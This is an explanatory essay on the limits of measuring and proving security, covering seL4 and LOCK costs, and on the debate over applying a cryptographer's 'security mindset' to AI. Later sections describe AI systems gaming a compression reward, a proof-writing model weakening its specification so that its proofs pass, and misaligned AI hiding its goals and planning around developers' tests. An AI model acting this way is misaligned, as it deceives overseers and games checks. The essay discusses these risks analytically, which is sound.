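The substitute measures people use can mislead. "Attack surface" measures the points where an outsider can reach a system, weighted by how much harm he could do there. Uninstalling a security program can reduce the attack surface while making the computer less safe. Counting known flaws is no better. The vulnerability database listed 153 flaws in OpenSSL and one in BoringSSL between 2010 and 2020, but 35 of the 59 flaws in the comparison above also affected BoringSSL.

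The absence of known flaws is also weak evidence that a library is secure. Blessing and colleagues had usable dates for 201 flaws in three libraries, and half of those flaws had been open to attack for more than 4.18 years before a fix appeared. In Mozilla's library the median was over 12 years.

### Why demands for more security have no natural end

Without a way to measure security, it is hard to say when a system is secure enough. The Microsoft researcher Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that this difficulty is built into the way people justify security measures.

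Herley begins with the fact that we can observe that a system is insecure, by watching someone break in, but can never observe that it is secure, because someone may break in tomorrow. Refuting the claim that a secure password needs at least 12 characters would therefore require showing that some shorter password is secure, which no observation can do. The same goes for any claim of the form "you aren't secure unless you do X". The list of required measures can grow with each new attack, and no experience can show that a measure should come off it. Herley used a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but anyone who believes in longer passwords can reply that he has been lucky so far.

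He considers some ways around this problem. A company could define security as meeting a list of goals, then check that it has met them. A break-in after that would show that the list was too short, but nothing could show that it was too long. A mathematical proof has to start from assumptions about what the attacker can do. If the defender underestimates the attacker, a successful attack will reveal the mistake, but if he overestimates the attacker, nothing will, and he goes on paying for protection he doesn't need.

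Together, these demands can be impossible to meet. Herley's slides *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) work through the advice to choose strong random passwords and never reuse one. Someone with 100 accounts and 40 bits of randomness per password has to memorise 100 × 40 = 4,000 bits, plus another 524 to remember which password goes with which account, which is like memorising 1,361 digits of pi. Each piece of advice may be enough to stop a particular attack, but the demands become impossible when people treat all of it as necessary.

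He acknowledges an important exception to his logic. A prediction with a deadline can be refuted. If someone claims that accounts with six-letter passwords will suffer more thefts next year than accounts with longer ones, a bank can count the thefts. Card companies can use comparisons like this to decide how much to spend on preventing fraud. The method works for frequent, fairly stable losses, but it is much less useful for attacks that have never happened or are so damaging that nobody wants to collect the data.

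### Ciphers face the same problem

The impossibility of proving security by observation can't explain the difference between ciphers and systems, because it applies to ciphers and other primitives too. Nobody can observe that AES is secure, and an absence of break-ins couldn't refute Schneier's claim that AES-128 needed 16 rounds. Keccak's designers increased its rounds from 18 to 24 because of an attack that nobody could run. Standard threat models give attackers powers they will never have, and no observation could show that this is too generous.

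One difference between ciphers and whole systems is that a cipher's designers claim a specific security level, and a single attack that beat it would prove them wrong. Herley and van Oorschot point out that a vague claim is easier to support and harder to refute, because more observations are consistent with it. A company that promises "strong security" can blame a break-in on a careless customer and keep making the promise.

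Cryptanalysts can attack AES without permission and publish what they find. Attacking a bank's network without permission is probably illegal. Even with the bank's permission, the results may stay secret, and they apply only to that bank's systems at the time of the test. Twenty years without a serious attack on AES is therefore much stronger evidence of security than twenty years without a reported break-in at a bank.

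The biggest difference between a cipher and a whole system may be that a cipher's designers can easily give critics the extra security they ask for. If a critic wants a longer key, users can switch to AES-256 for little extra computation, and nobody has to work out whether the critic was right. The demands also don't conflict, since a cipher can have both a longer key and more rounds. At 256 bits, critics run out of plausible attackers to point to, and most stop asking for longer keys, although they could logically still demand 512 bits.

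The demands can even fall again. After years of failed attacks on Keccak, its designers offered faster versions with half the rounds. That record gave them a basis for their judgement, though Herley could fairly reply that it doesn't prove 12 rounds are enough. Anyone who disagrees with the designers can still use 24.

The person who runs a hospital's network has no such record. If she adds another login step, nurses may lose time at every bedside, and if she postpones an update to keep the scanners running, she leaves a known flaw unfixed. She has to refuse some demands, and she can't tell from a year without incidents whether she refused the right ones.

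## What does it cost to build a whole system to the same standard?

A few teams have tried to make an operating system as trustworthy as a cipher. They chose the part everything else depends on, wrote down exactly what it must do, and tried to prove mathematically that it does. Their records show how much work such a proof takes and how much of the system it does not cover.

### The highest class in the Orange Book

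The US military wanted computers that could hold secret and unclassified files together without leaking the secrets. In 1983 the government published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for judging such machines, with classes from C1, the lowest, to A1, the highest.

Systems in the A and B classes had to enforce two rules. A program working at the secret level could read unclassified files, but it could not write to them. Without the ban on writing, an attacker could trick someone with a secret clearance into running a program that copied secrets into an unclassified file. In *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System*, Smith (2001) explains that these rules looked simple but were very hard to enforce, because programs can signal to each other in unexpected ways. For instance, a secret-level program could encode a message by filling and emptying the disk in a pattern, and an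 unclassified program could read it by checking the free space.

The evaluators concentrated on the trusted computing base, the parts whose failure alone can defeat the system's security. For class A1, developers had to keep this base small enough for outsiders to examine. They also had to specify its security goals and design in formal logic, and supply evidence that the code matched both.

Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, aimed for A1 with its VAX VMM Security Kernel. A virtual machine monitor (VMM) divides one computer into several simulated ones, each with its own operating system, so secret and unclassified work can run separately. Lipner, who had helped conceive the kernel, writes in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) that Digital cancelled the evaluation in 1990 because too few customers wanted the product. Smith writes that the kernel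 still ended up in one commercial computer, the VAX 8800, but agrees that it never received an A1 rating.

Other companies judged the market the same way. Lipner's table lists 76 completed evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including repeat evaluations of the same product. Only four were at A1, while 60 were at C2 or B1, which vendors could reach by modifying ordinary products.

Besides being expensive, systems built to this standard could be hard to use. A military message system built on the Orange Book's security model proved almost unusable when the Naval Research Laboratory tested it. People who handle secrets sometimes have good reasons to move information to a lower classification level, so real systems needed "trusted" programs that could break the model's rules. But each exception made the proof a weaker guarantee of the system's security.

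### What LOCK cost

The costs of LOCK, another attempt at A1, are unusually well documented because its developers worked under a government contract and had to record their hours. The programme cost about $23 million between 1987 and 1992. The software alone took 211,391 hours, or about 106 person-years at 2,000 hours a year.

LOCK's trusted computing base had 115,887 lines of code. Fewer than 1,000 ran in the processor's most privileged mode. The rest included the device drivers and the code that managed storage and running programs, and a mistake in any of these could also have defeated the system's security.

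Formal specifications and proofs for LOCK took 37,581 hours, which added 58 per cent to the cost of the security-critical software. The finished system ran at about 97 per cent of the speed of the manufacturer's ordinary Unix system, so nearly all the expense came before anyone used it, as with a cipher. But a cipher's designers can spread that expense over billions of devices, whereas LOCK had few customers, all of them military or government.

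The formal work found 68 per cent of the flaws that the team detected in LOCK's critical security mechanisms. It was much less useful for the product as a whole. LOCK became the Standard Mail Guard, which passes email between networks at different levels of secrecy. Only 14 per cent of the flaws found during that project were of a type that formal methods could have detected. The others lay outside what the team had modelled.

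The developers completed their proofs and shipped the product but never finished a full A1 evaluation. Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, recalls that the software was hard to move to newer hardware, and that the National Security Agency didn't want to repeat the process for a more portable version. AES, by contrast, has run on several generations of hardware without any change to its design.

### What the seL4 team proved

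In the best-known later attempt, a team in Australia proved much more about a much smaller program, a microkernel called seL4. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the machine, so a bug anywhere in it can compromise the whole machine. A microkernel is a kernel stripped down to the few functions that need this control, with device drivers and file systems running outside it as ordinary programs. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of code, and in July 2009 the team completed a proof that the code does what its specification requires.

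*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification defines what each request to the kernel should achieve. A more detailed specification, translated automatically from a working prototype, defines how the kernel does it. The third level is the kernel's C code. The team proved that the C code can do only what the detailed specification allows, and that the detailed specification allows only what the abstract one does. A program called Isabelle/HOL checked every step of the proof.

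This chain greatly reduced the work needed for later proofs. To show that one program can't alter another's data without permission, the team only had to prove it for the abstract specification, and the result then held for the C code too. That took 7.4 person-months, about a tenth of their estimate for a direct proof about the code.

Proving that secrets can't leak took 40.7 person-months, because code can follow its specification and still leak them. If the specification allows a kernel to do either of two things, the code could choose between them according to a secret. The team therefore had to rewrite the abstract specification to remove such choices, and repair the existing proofs to match.

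| | LOCK | seL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of trusted code | 115,887 | About 8,700 |
| Total effort | About 106 person-years | 22.7 person-years |
| Formal work compared with writing the trusted software | 0.6 times as much | 9 times as much |
| Cost per line | About $200 | $362 |
| What the proofs cover | The design, with other evidence about the code | The design and the code |

The costs per line are only roughly comparable. LOCK's is the $23 million, not adjusted for inflation, divided by the lines of trusted code, and it includes hardware and management. The seL4 figures cover the original correctness proof but leave out about 8.5 person-years of later work, which included the security proofs.

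Building seL4 took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took 20.5, nine of which went into tools and libraries that other projects could use. Klein and colleagues expect that a team using the same methods on a new kernel would need eight person-years in all, or $127 a line. A standard estimating tool gives four person-years for a kernel of this size without a proof. microkerneldude's *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post by a member of the team, likewise says that a comparable unverified kernel was only two to three times cheaper.

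These are the developers' estimates of their own method, and much of the effort data is approximate. Certification, the alternative they compare it with, is expensive too. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, cites a rule of thumb of $1,000 a line at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, the international scheme that replaced the Orange Book. At that price, certifying seL4 would have cost $8.7 million, without any proof about the code.

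Before the team began verifying the C code in earnest, other people using the kernel had found 16 defects. Verification exposed another 144. Most were simple, such as typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

### What the proof assumes, and what happens when the code changes

As Klein (2009) explained, the first proof of seL4 assumed that the compiler, which translates C into machine code, worked correctly. It made the same assumption about the hardware, the code that starts the machine, the management of the processor's caches and a small amount of code written directly in machine instructions. Two more person-years of work removed the assumption about the compiler by extending the proof from the C code to the machine code that runs. The other assumptions remained, so a processor that leaked secrets through its timing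 could compromise seL4's security without contradicting any theorem about it.

The results also apply only to particular versions and settings. In 2014 they covered seL4 on two generations of ARM processor but not on Intel chips. An engineer must configure the system in specific ways to get the guarantee about secrets, because the proof uncovered routes for leaking information that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years.

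Cryptographers can add rounds to a cipher as a margin against attacks they don't yet know about, but a proof about a system has no similar margin. If the proof relies on a false assumption about the hardware, it doesn't guarantee anything about how the system will behave, and a longer or more careful proof from the same assumption wouldn't help.

Changes to the code also take a lot of work to verify. Small optimisations that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. A larger change, which added interrupts and memory management, took several person-months to design and write, then one and a half to two person-years to verify. The new code relied on new invariants, which are facts that must stay true whatever the kernel does, and the team had to show that every existing operation preserved them.

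### Why the code for a cipher is easier to prove

Programmers have verified cryptographic code too, and people use it far more widely than they ever used an A1 operating system. HACL* is a library of verified code for common primitives, including ChaCha20 and SHA-256, and Firefox uses parts of it. Its developers proved that the code computes the function in the published standard and never reads or writes outside its own memory. They also proved that the steps it takes and the memory addresses it looks up don't depend on secret data, which prevents the most common timing leaks.

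A cipher suits this treatment partly because its standard already defines the correct output for every input, so nobody has to negotiate a specification. To encrypt one block, the program takes a key and 16 bytes of data, repeats a fixed sequence of steps, called a round, and stops. It doesn't wait for other programs or share memory with them, and earlier runs can't affect its output. Because the rounds repeat, a proof can deal with one round and then with the repetition, as a review of the design can.

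An operating system kernel keeps a great deal of information from one request to the next, and any program can make any request at any moment. Proving a kernel correct is hard largely because each operation has to be checked against each invariant. A kernel with 20 operations and 50 invariants has 1,000 combinations to check, and doubling both numbers raises that to 4,000. The cost of proof per line can therefore rise as a kernel grows, so multiplying seL4's $362 per line by the length of a larger program probably gives too low an estimate. Even that estimate is $42 million for a program as long as LOCK's trusted code, and $3.6 billion for one of ten million lines.

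Proofs about cryptographic code can show that a program computes AES correctly, but not that AES is hard to break. They also can't stop a bank's programmer from using the same nonce twice. But they do cheaply remove a class of mistakes that testing often misses. In *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security*, Chong, Guttman and colleagues (2016) say that mathematical methods are flourishing in cryptography, and that formal methods played a key part in discovering FREAK, a flaw that affected about a third of all TLS servers in 2015.

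### Two cost curves

The toy model below shows why spending on ciphers and spending on systems change so differently as the stakes rise. Its formulas and prices are illustrations, not measurements.

For a cipher, suppose each bit of key costs a, the loss from a break would be L, and the chance of a break is 2^(−k) for a key of k bits. The owner wants to minimise the cost of the key plus the expected loss:

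a·k + L·2^(−k)

One more bit is worth buying until it saves only as much as it costs. Setting the derivative to zero gives

k = log₂(L·ln 2 / a)

If L rises a millionfold, the best key length grows by log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. The expected loss at the best key length is a/ln 2, or about 1.44a, which doesn't depend on L.

For a whole system, the model uses a rule attributed to Adi Shamir. Grigg (2005), in *Pareto-Secure*, lists it among three laws of security from Shamir's Turing Award lecture: to halve your vulnerability, you have to double your expenditure. If x is the spending on security, the chance of a loss is then c/x for some constant c, and the owner wants to minimise

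x + L·c/x

The best amount to spend is x = √(L·c), and the remaining expected loss is also √(L·c). If L rises a millionfold, both rise a thousandfold.

The table assumes that a key bit costs $1 and that c is $10,000. A company that spends $20,000 on security therefore has a one-in-two chance of suffering the loss, and one that spends $40,000 has a one-in-four chance.

| Loss at stake | Best spending on the cipher | Expected loss left | Best spending on the system | Expected loss left |
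|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $19 | $1.44 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $1 billion | $29 | $1.44 | $3.2 million | $3.2 million |
| $1 trillion | $39 | $1.44 | $100 million | $100 million |

The system's owner spends more as the stakes rise, but spending grows much more slowly than the possible loss. It falls from a tenth of that loss in the top row to a ten-thousandth in the bottom one. However, the risk that it makes sense to leave in place keeps growing, while for the cipher it stays at $1.44.

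Cryptographers insist that the risk be negligible whatever is at stake, rather than minimising a sum like this. If the system's owner demanded the same, with an expected loss of $1.44 on a possible loss of $1 trillion, she would have to spend $10,000 × 10^12 / 1.44, or about $7 quadrillion, which is dozens of times what the world produces in a year.

Both curves leave out important facts. The cipher curve is calculated for an attacker who makes only one guess at the key. An attacker who can make 2^80 guesses multiplies the chance of a break by 2^80, so the owner needs 80 more bits, which brings the total in the bottom row to about 119. The curve also leaves out attacks other than guessing. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that somebody will discover a shortcut that makes key length irrelevant, and $1 trillion is at stake, the expected loss rises by $1 million however long the key is.

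Shamir's rule is a rule of thumb that nobody has tested by measurement. It probably underestimates the benefit of the first few dollars, since changing a default password costs almost nothing and can stop many attacks. It sometimes overestimates the benefit of spending, because security software can have flaws of its own that leave a computer more exposed.

The rule also doesn't account for a change of method. The seL4 team estimates that a verified kernel takes twice the effort of an ordinary one, so the rule would predict half as many flaws. But verification removed nine times as many defects from the C code as earlier use had found, and it ruled out any further departure from the specification as long as the assumptions hold. For a small component, then, the number of flaws can drop suddenly as effort increases. After that, spending more on the same component achieves very little, and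 the owner has to look at everything around it.

Grigg gives an example of how little a strong component can do for a weak system. Suppose a four-digit PIN is the key to a strong cipher. An attacker needs at most 10,000 guesses, so replacing DES with AES doesn't help. Only a longer PIN would, and it would need 17 digits to match even the 56 bits of DES. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, as it would for any other key, but adding bits to a PIN is much harder because the customer has to remember them.

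### Is imperfect security good enough?

In the early 2000s the computer scientist Butler Lampson argued for stopping well short of perfect security. Security costs money and gets in people's way, he said, and most people have suffered little harm from doing without it, so they buy as little as they can get away with. He thought this was often reasonable. A front-door lock won't stop a determined burglar, and householders rely on the police to make burglary risky. In the same way, a computer's owner should compare the price of protection with the likely loss, and keep some money for recovering afterwards.

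The Orange Book's customers behaved much as Lampson would have predicted. Lipner, who spent years on high-assurance systems, concludes that the programme did more harm than good, partly because it diverted researchers into work that customers didn't value. When outsiders began looking for flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, they found that officially evaluated products fared no better than others. In 2014 the US evaluation scheme announced that broad examinations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost. But most of the evaluated products were evaluated in the lower classes, which required little formal proof, so their record is weak evidence against seL4's methods.

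Lampson's argument works best when losses are limited, fairly frequent and repairable, as with card fraud. It is less convincing for irreversible losses, such as the exposure of an informant's name, or for attackers the police can't reach.

People who favour high assurance reply that nobody has to perfect the whole system. If a small kernel reliably keeps programs apart, a flaw in a photo viewer can't expose the password manager, so only the kernel and the password manager need rigorous treatment. And the kernel's developers have to prove it correct only once. At $362 a line, seL4 cost about $3.1 million, less than a quarter of what NIST had spent on AES by 2001. That is about $3 per device across a million devices, and less than a cent across a billion. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a project to build a military drone's software on seL4, and the project reused the existing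 kernel and its proofs.

Chong and colleagues go further, calling formal methods the only reliable way to achieve security and privacy. A tester can show that particular attacks fail, but a proof can cover every attack that can be described in the model, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

The reply is strong for the kernel. Reuse made AES cheap to review, and a verified kernel can benefit in the same way if enough people adopt it. But a kernel can only stop programs from doing what they lack permission to do. A mail program has to read the user's mail, so if an attacker takes over the program, the kernel will still correctly give it access. Trusted code can also accumulate quickly outside the kernel. In LOCK, more than 99 per cent of it lay outside the most privileged part.

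Proofs about separate parts also don't automatically combine into a proof about the whole. Chong and colleagues blame many failures on mismatches between layers and list guarantees for whole systems as an open research problem. Engineers have made some progress. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) describes ways to build larger verified systems on seL4, including a method that generates a program and its proof together. The 2016 blog post described this line of work as a step towards making verified software no more expensive than ordinary software.

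### What cheaper proofs would change

Language models can write both code and proofs. Writing proofs is a good task for a model that nobody trusts, because a checker such as Isabelle can accept or reject a proof written for it without anyone having to follow the argument. By contrast, people had to check Anthropic's attack on seven-round AES themselves.

The seL4 figures suggest how much money this could save. Klein and colleagues expect a new verified kernel to take eight person-years. The design and code account for about 2.2 of these, the specifications for perhaps half a person-year, and the proofs for most of the rest. If a model could write all the proofs at no cost, the total would fall to about 2.7 person-years, or roughly $43 a line, which is less work than the estimating tool predicts for an ordinary kernel.

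That is a limit calculated from figures published in 2014, not a measurement of what any model has achieved. It also assumes that the specification is right before the proof begins. The seL4 team made about 500 changes to their two specifications while working on the first part of the proof, and about half of those changes corrected mistakes in the algorithms or design. The people working on the proof discovered these mistakes. A model doing the same work would have to report such problems clearly. If it could edit the specification, it might make the proof succeed by weakening the guarantees it requires of the kernel, and the checker would accept the result.

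Proofs that take little human effort might help most with maintenance. The large change to seL4 took several times as long to verify as to write, which gives developers a strong reason to leave verified code alone. If a model could repair the proofs overnight, developers could change a verified program almost as often as an ordinary one, though people would still have to read each change to the specification.

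AI also makes it cheaper to find flaws, as Mythos Preview's search of OpenBSD showed. In the toy model, cheaper attacks mean a larger c. If c rises a hundredfold, the best amount to spend on a system and the remaining expected loss both rise tenfold.

For a small kernel, most of the work has been in the proofs. Writing the seL4 specifications took half a person-year and the proofs took eleven, so a tool that writes proofs would remove most of that work. For a whole system, the specification is probably the harder part. The Orange Book set a precise rule that companies could enforce, but it was the wrong rule for people who needed to send each other email. In the Standard Mail Guard project, 86 per cent of the flaws were of types that formal methods couldn't detect, so automating proofs of the same properties would have left them in place. A bank's staff would have to agree on rules for resetting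 passwords before anyone could prove that its software followed them.

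## Why do some argue that AI needs the cryptographer's standard?

Even a proof as laborious as seL4's covers only a small part of a working system. Some people who work on AI safety nevertheless argue that developers of powerful AI must think like cryptographers. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI. He works on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend.

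He made the case in two fictional dialogues published by MIRI in November 2017, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* and *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. In them, a security professional called Coral tries to explain her work to a philanthropist called Amber. *AI safety mindset*, an article on the reference site Arbital, applies the same ideas to AI in more detail.

### How a search finds rare flaws

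Coral asks Amber to imagine a program that accepts one kilobyte of input at a time. There are about 10^2,400 possible inputs, and the program misbehaves on 10^100 of them. Only one input in 10^2,300 is bad, so if a billion random inputs arrive every second, the program will almost certainly not fail before the end of the universe. But somebody who understands the program can work out a bad input and send it straight away.

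Yudkowsky thinks the attacker's malice matters less than the attacker's search for weaknesses. He calls this kind of search optimisation, meaning any process that systematically looks for whatever scores highest on some measure. Developers train AI systems by optimisation, and a capable system may also search for plans that achieve its goal. Either search can find strange results that would almost never occur by chance.

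The Arbital article gives the example of the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who once suggested that an AI rewarded for finding better ways to compress its sensory data would take up science and art, since both reveal patterns. Yudkowsky points out that the AI could score far higher by building a device that encrypts a long string of zeros, displays the result and then reveals the key. The encrypted data looks random, so the AI can't compress it until the key arrives, and then it can compress it to almost nothing. The proposal goes wrong without an attacker, because Schmidhuber hadn't looked for the highest-scoring behaviour as hard as the AI would.

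A critic in the comments on Arbital accepted this argument, which concerns developers who train a system for some goal and dislike what the goal turns out to require. But the critic said Yudkowsky often relies on a stronger argument, that a system trained for one goal may end up pursuing a different one, perhaps while hiding the fact. The critic agreed that this could happen but thought Yudkowsky had not shown that it resembles a security problem. Yudkowsky replied that evolution selected people for having descendants and produced people who care about many other things, and that a system with the wrong goal might deliberately pass for one with the right goal. Developers could then fix every difference they could see and still miss others, just as a programmer can fix every security hole he knows about and still miss some.

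### Ordinary paranoia and fewer assumptions

Yudkowsky borrows the term "security mindset" from Schneier, who noticed that a company selling ant farms would post a tube of live ants to any address a customer wrote on a card. Schneier realized that a customer could use this to send ants to a stranger, while most people see only a convenient service. Yudkowsky calls imagining attacks and blocking them "ordinary paranoia", and considers it the easier half of the security mindset.

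His main example of the harder half is a file of passwords. A programmer with ordinary paranoia imagines somebody stealing the file, so he encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere on the computer. If that seems weak, he can encrypt the key too and hide a second key, and so on, up to seven keys. But the computer must still be able to recover the passwords, so an attacker might find a way to make it do so. A bug that lets someone read the disk directly would also probably expose all seven hiding places, so they aren't independent obstacles.

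A better solution is to store only a hash of each password. When a user types a password, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored value. A thief who copies the file gets no passwords from it directly, so the system's security no longer depends on keeping the file secret. Yudkowsky would still protect the file in case the hash function has a hidden flaw, but only as a backup to a primary defence that is "supposed to just work and be unassailable". He compares people who rely on the weaker protections alone to an amateur who applies twenty home-made codes in a row, which an intern at the National Security Agency breaks in an afternoon.

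Other people who work on AI safety put more trust in layered defences. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts that no single brilliant idea will solve the problem and calls for defence in depth, or the "Swiss cheese" approach, in which each layer has holes but the holes seldom line up. The protection this gives depends on how often the holes line up. Suppose five layers each stop 90 per cent of dangerous failures. If the layers are independent, one failure in 100,000 gets through. If they share a weakness that lets 1 per cent of failures past all five, at least 1,000 in 100,000 get through, and adding a sixth layer with the same weakness won't lower that minimum.

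Yudkowsky's advice for AI follows the same reasoning as the password example. When someone told him that an AI system was unlikely to improve itself too far overnight, while nobody was watching, he answered that a designer shouldn't have to guess. The system could measure its own progress and, after a set amount, suspend itself until a programmer had checked it. If the measurement worked, this would be safe however fast the system improved. He would also have a system wait for permission before using a new ability, because an operator with a stop button might be too slow.

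He doubts that many people can learn to find such defences. A commenter who defended him on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* conceded that he had given little evidence for this. The password example suggests that talent is only part of the explanation, since any competent programmer can now hash a password by following standard advice. The solution also depends on a hash function, a primitive that other people designed and spent years trying to break. Without one, even someone with an excellent security mindset would have had to keep hiding keys.

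### Three claims that people run together

The phrase "security mindset" can refer to at least three demands, which differ greatly in what they cost.

| Demand | Applied to the password file | Does Yudkowsky make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Look for failures | Imagine how someone could steal the file | Yes |
| Reduce assumptions | Store hashes, so that a stolen file doesn't directly reveal passwords | Yes, and this is his main point |
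| Get near-absolute assurance | Have overwhelming evidence that no attacker can log in | Not for whole systems |

Anyone can look for failures, and it is worth doing even for a modest product. Reducing assumptions takes more skill, but it can simplify a system and so save work later.

Yudkowsky doesn't demand certainty. His character Coral denies that hashing passwords makes a system absolutely secure, since a user might still choose "password" as a password, or an attacker might read a password from the computer's memory as the user types it. She thinks people with a security mindset sometimes fail to build secure systems, while people without it always fail if the system is at all complex. The Arbital article doesn't demand complete proofs either. Yudkowsky notes that cryptographers use RSA even though nobody has proved that factoring large numbers is hard.

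One of Coral's exercises shows how much weaker her standard for a whole system can be than the standard for a cipher. She asks Amber to replace "nobody can guess the password" with checkable statements of fact. They arrive at passwords with at least 50 bits of randomness, at least a second between guesses, an attack that lasts less than a month, and fewer than 300,000 simultaneous connections. An attacker at those limits makes about 780 billion guesses and has roughly one chance in 1,400 of finding a given password. Against a random 128-bit key, the same number of guesses would have about two chances in 10^27. Coral offers her figures as practice in stating assumptions, not as a target, but she doesn't object that the odds are too high.

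Yudkowsky is much stricter about known flaws. He writes that if NASA engineers learned that a space probe's software would crash when seven planets lined up, they would fix it without asking how likely that was, because the flaw shows that the design is wrong. He proposes an "Omni Test" for AI on the same principle. If a system would harm people if it knew everything and could do anything, its designers have built the wrong system, even if it is now too weak to do any damage.

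This resembles the academic definition of a break, which includes attacks that nobody could carry out in practice. The Omni Test is stricter in one way, because it doesn't limit the AI's power as a cipher's threat model limits the attacker's computing power. Yudkowsky can set this stricter standard because the test concerns the AI's aims rather than the strength of a barrier around it. He thinks nobody can obtain barriers that would reliably hold a far more intelligent system. In his view, a security professional should answer "Please don't have the fate of the world depend on that" if asked for an operating system that would stay unhackable for a century with the world at stake.

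So he sets a near-absolute standard for the design but doesn't claim that anyone could be nearly certain of having met it. Confidence in a cipher comes mostly from decades of public attempts to break it. He recommends outside scrutiny for AI safety schemes too, but a scheme for the first AI more capable than people could not have a comparable record.

### What security specialists concluded

Some people with security experience have hoped to avoid the problem of an AI's goals. In 2012 the computer scientist Nick Szabo wrote that questions about the goals of intelligent machines were hopelessly vague, and that people should work on computer security instead. He argued that if engineers could make computers as resistant to malicious software as symmetric ciphers are to codebreakers, it wouldn't matter how intelligent the software was or what its goals were.

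In *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012), Wei Dai explained why he had given up a similar hope. He had written a widely used cryptography library, partly to help people defend themselves against future superhuman intelligences. He came to think that the economics of security favour the attacker in every field except cryptography, and he noted that even specialist security software such as OpenSSL kept turning out to have flaws. The Heartbleed bug, found in OpenSSL two years later, fitted his view. The proof of seL4 is a partial exception, since it covers only a small component.

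Dai also argued that a general definition of security has to refer to goals. Suppose a man still has his house and robot servant, but a hostile AI has persuaded the robot to serve the AI's interests while the robot believes it is still serving its owner's. Whether the man's property is secure depends on what he wants and what the robot is now trying to do. Dai concluded that fully solving security would be about as hard as alignment, which he called "Friendliness". Szabo's short reply recommended law, which people have tested on one another for centuries, and software that checks whether other programs have met stated conditions before using their output. Those checks could catch a program that breaks a written rule, but they don't answer Dai's question of what the rules should be.

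Ten years later, *Security Mindset* (2022), by a security professional who writes as elspood, drew lessons for AI from two decades of attacking and defending software. Every year, one client's web pages had the same flaw, which let attackers insert their own code. Each time, the client's programmers blocked the latest example instead of making the pages treat all such input as plain text. After a decade of failing to solve such problems, elspood spent many years looking for ways to make whole classes of flaw impossible, and found workable ones for only about 80 per cent of flaws in web applications. By elspood's estimate, if software makers offered a million dollars for a flaw, at most a few substantial programs could go a year without a payout.

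The post also comes closer than Yudkowsky's texts to demanding near-absolute assurance. According to elspood, assurance requires formal proof, and a result known as the halting problem makes some kinds of proof impossible. A commenter in the thread *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible* pointed out that the result rules out only a checker that gives the right verdict on every program. A checker that sometimes returns "not sure" can still confirm that particular programs are secure, if they were written with proof in mind. elspood agreed, and added that alignment differs from software security in many ways and might even be solved sooner. The post is therefore better evidence about how organisations treat known dangers than about how AI systems will behave.

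### Is machine learning like computer security?

In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), alignment researcher Quintin Pope questions whether intuitions from security apply to AI at all. He points out that security experts' habits seem strange in most other fields, and that machine learning has peculiarities of its own. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model (successive stages of its computation) and it will still work nearly as well, whereas swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually produces nonsense or a security hole. Engineers can also often double a model's size without changing anything else.

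These examples show that models tolerate many changes that engineers didn't choose for the harm they would do. But Coral's one-kilobyte program is also very reliable on random inputs, so this tolerance is weak evidence of what a determined search could find.

Pope also argues that the training process, unlike an attacker, doesn't search for ways to defeat a safeguard. A filter that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But he thinks a training method that gives an AI good values 99 per cent of the time is very close to a full solution, because the training process won't adapt to defeat the method. He doesn't think an aligned system must withstand every possible input. Torture or starvation could make anyone behave badly, yet we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. He thinks the important question is whether a person or an AI tries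 to avoid such situations.

The usual reply is that the finished system may work against its developers even if the training process doesn't. An AI with harmful aims could notice its developers' tests and plan around them, as an attacker would. Pope accepts that such an AI would be an adversary, but denies that the possibility of building one makes today's research adversarial. His opponents answer that training searches possible programs for one that scores well. They argue that most scoring rules would produce something unwanted, so developers need a security mindset to choose the right rule.

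Both sides want to avoid creating a hostile system in the first place, but they disagree about how easily training produces one. Pope rejects Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution because evolution shaped each person's values only indirectly, through the genome and how people learn, whereas training acts directly on an AI's behaviour and values. Evidence from trained models can help to settle this disagreement, but analogies to ciphers or evolution can't. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) similarly argues that a more recent book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence.

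Even if Pope is right that nothing adapts to the training method, a method that works 99 per cent of the time may not be reliable enough. If developers used it to train 100 systems and the results were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be 63 per cent. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how much damage one failure could do.

### The PayPal objection

The second dialogue is about a company that plans to send out drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries. Its founder wants to prove that the drones work before he thinks about security. Coral replies that nobody can add security at the end, and that a secure version would take at least 50% longer or two years longer to develop, whichever is less. She adds that OpenBSD can't do a tenth of what the popular operating system Ubuntu does, because OpenBSD's developers can't review that much code carefully enough.

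One commenter answered that PayPal's founders hadn't expected fraud to be a problem, yet the company succeeded largely because it became good at fighting fraud. Another, who had worked in fraud prevention, said that a hundredfold rise in card fraud losses would put companies out of business, but that they reject many of the precautions security experts recommend because such a rise is unlikely.

Yudkowsky had already conceded part of this. Coral says that fixing bugs as they appear is sensible when a failure can't destroy anything important. She points out through her questions that the drone company couldn't repay every customer if it lost all the goods in transit on one day, and that it doesn't check paper receipts daily to catch problems in time. PayPal could learn from fraud because it survived each loss, could see that money was missing and had time to change its methods. People are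 also less likely to remember the payment companies that fraud ruined.

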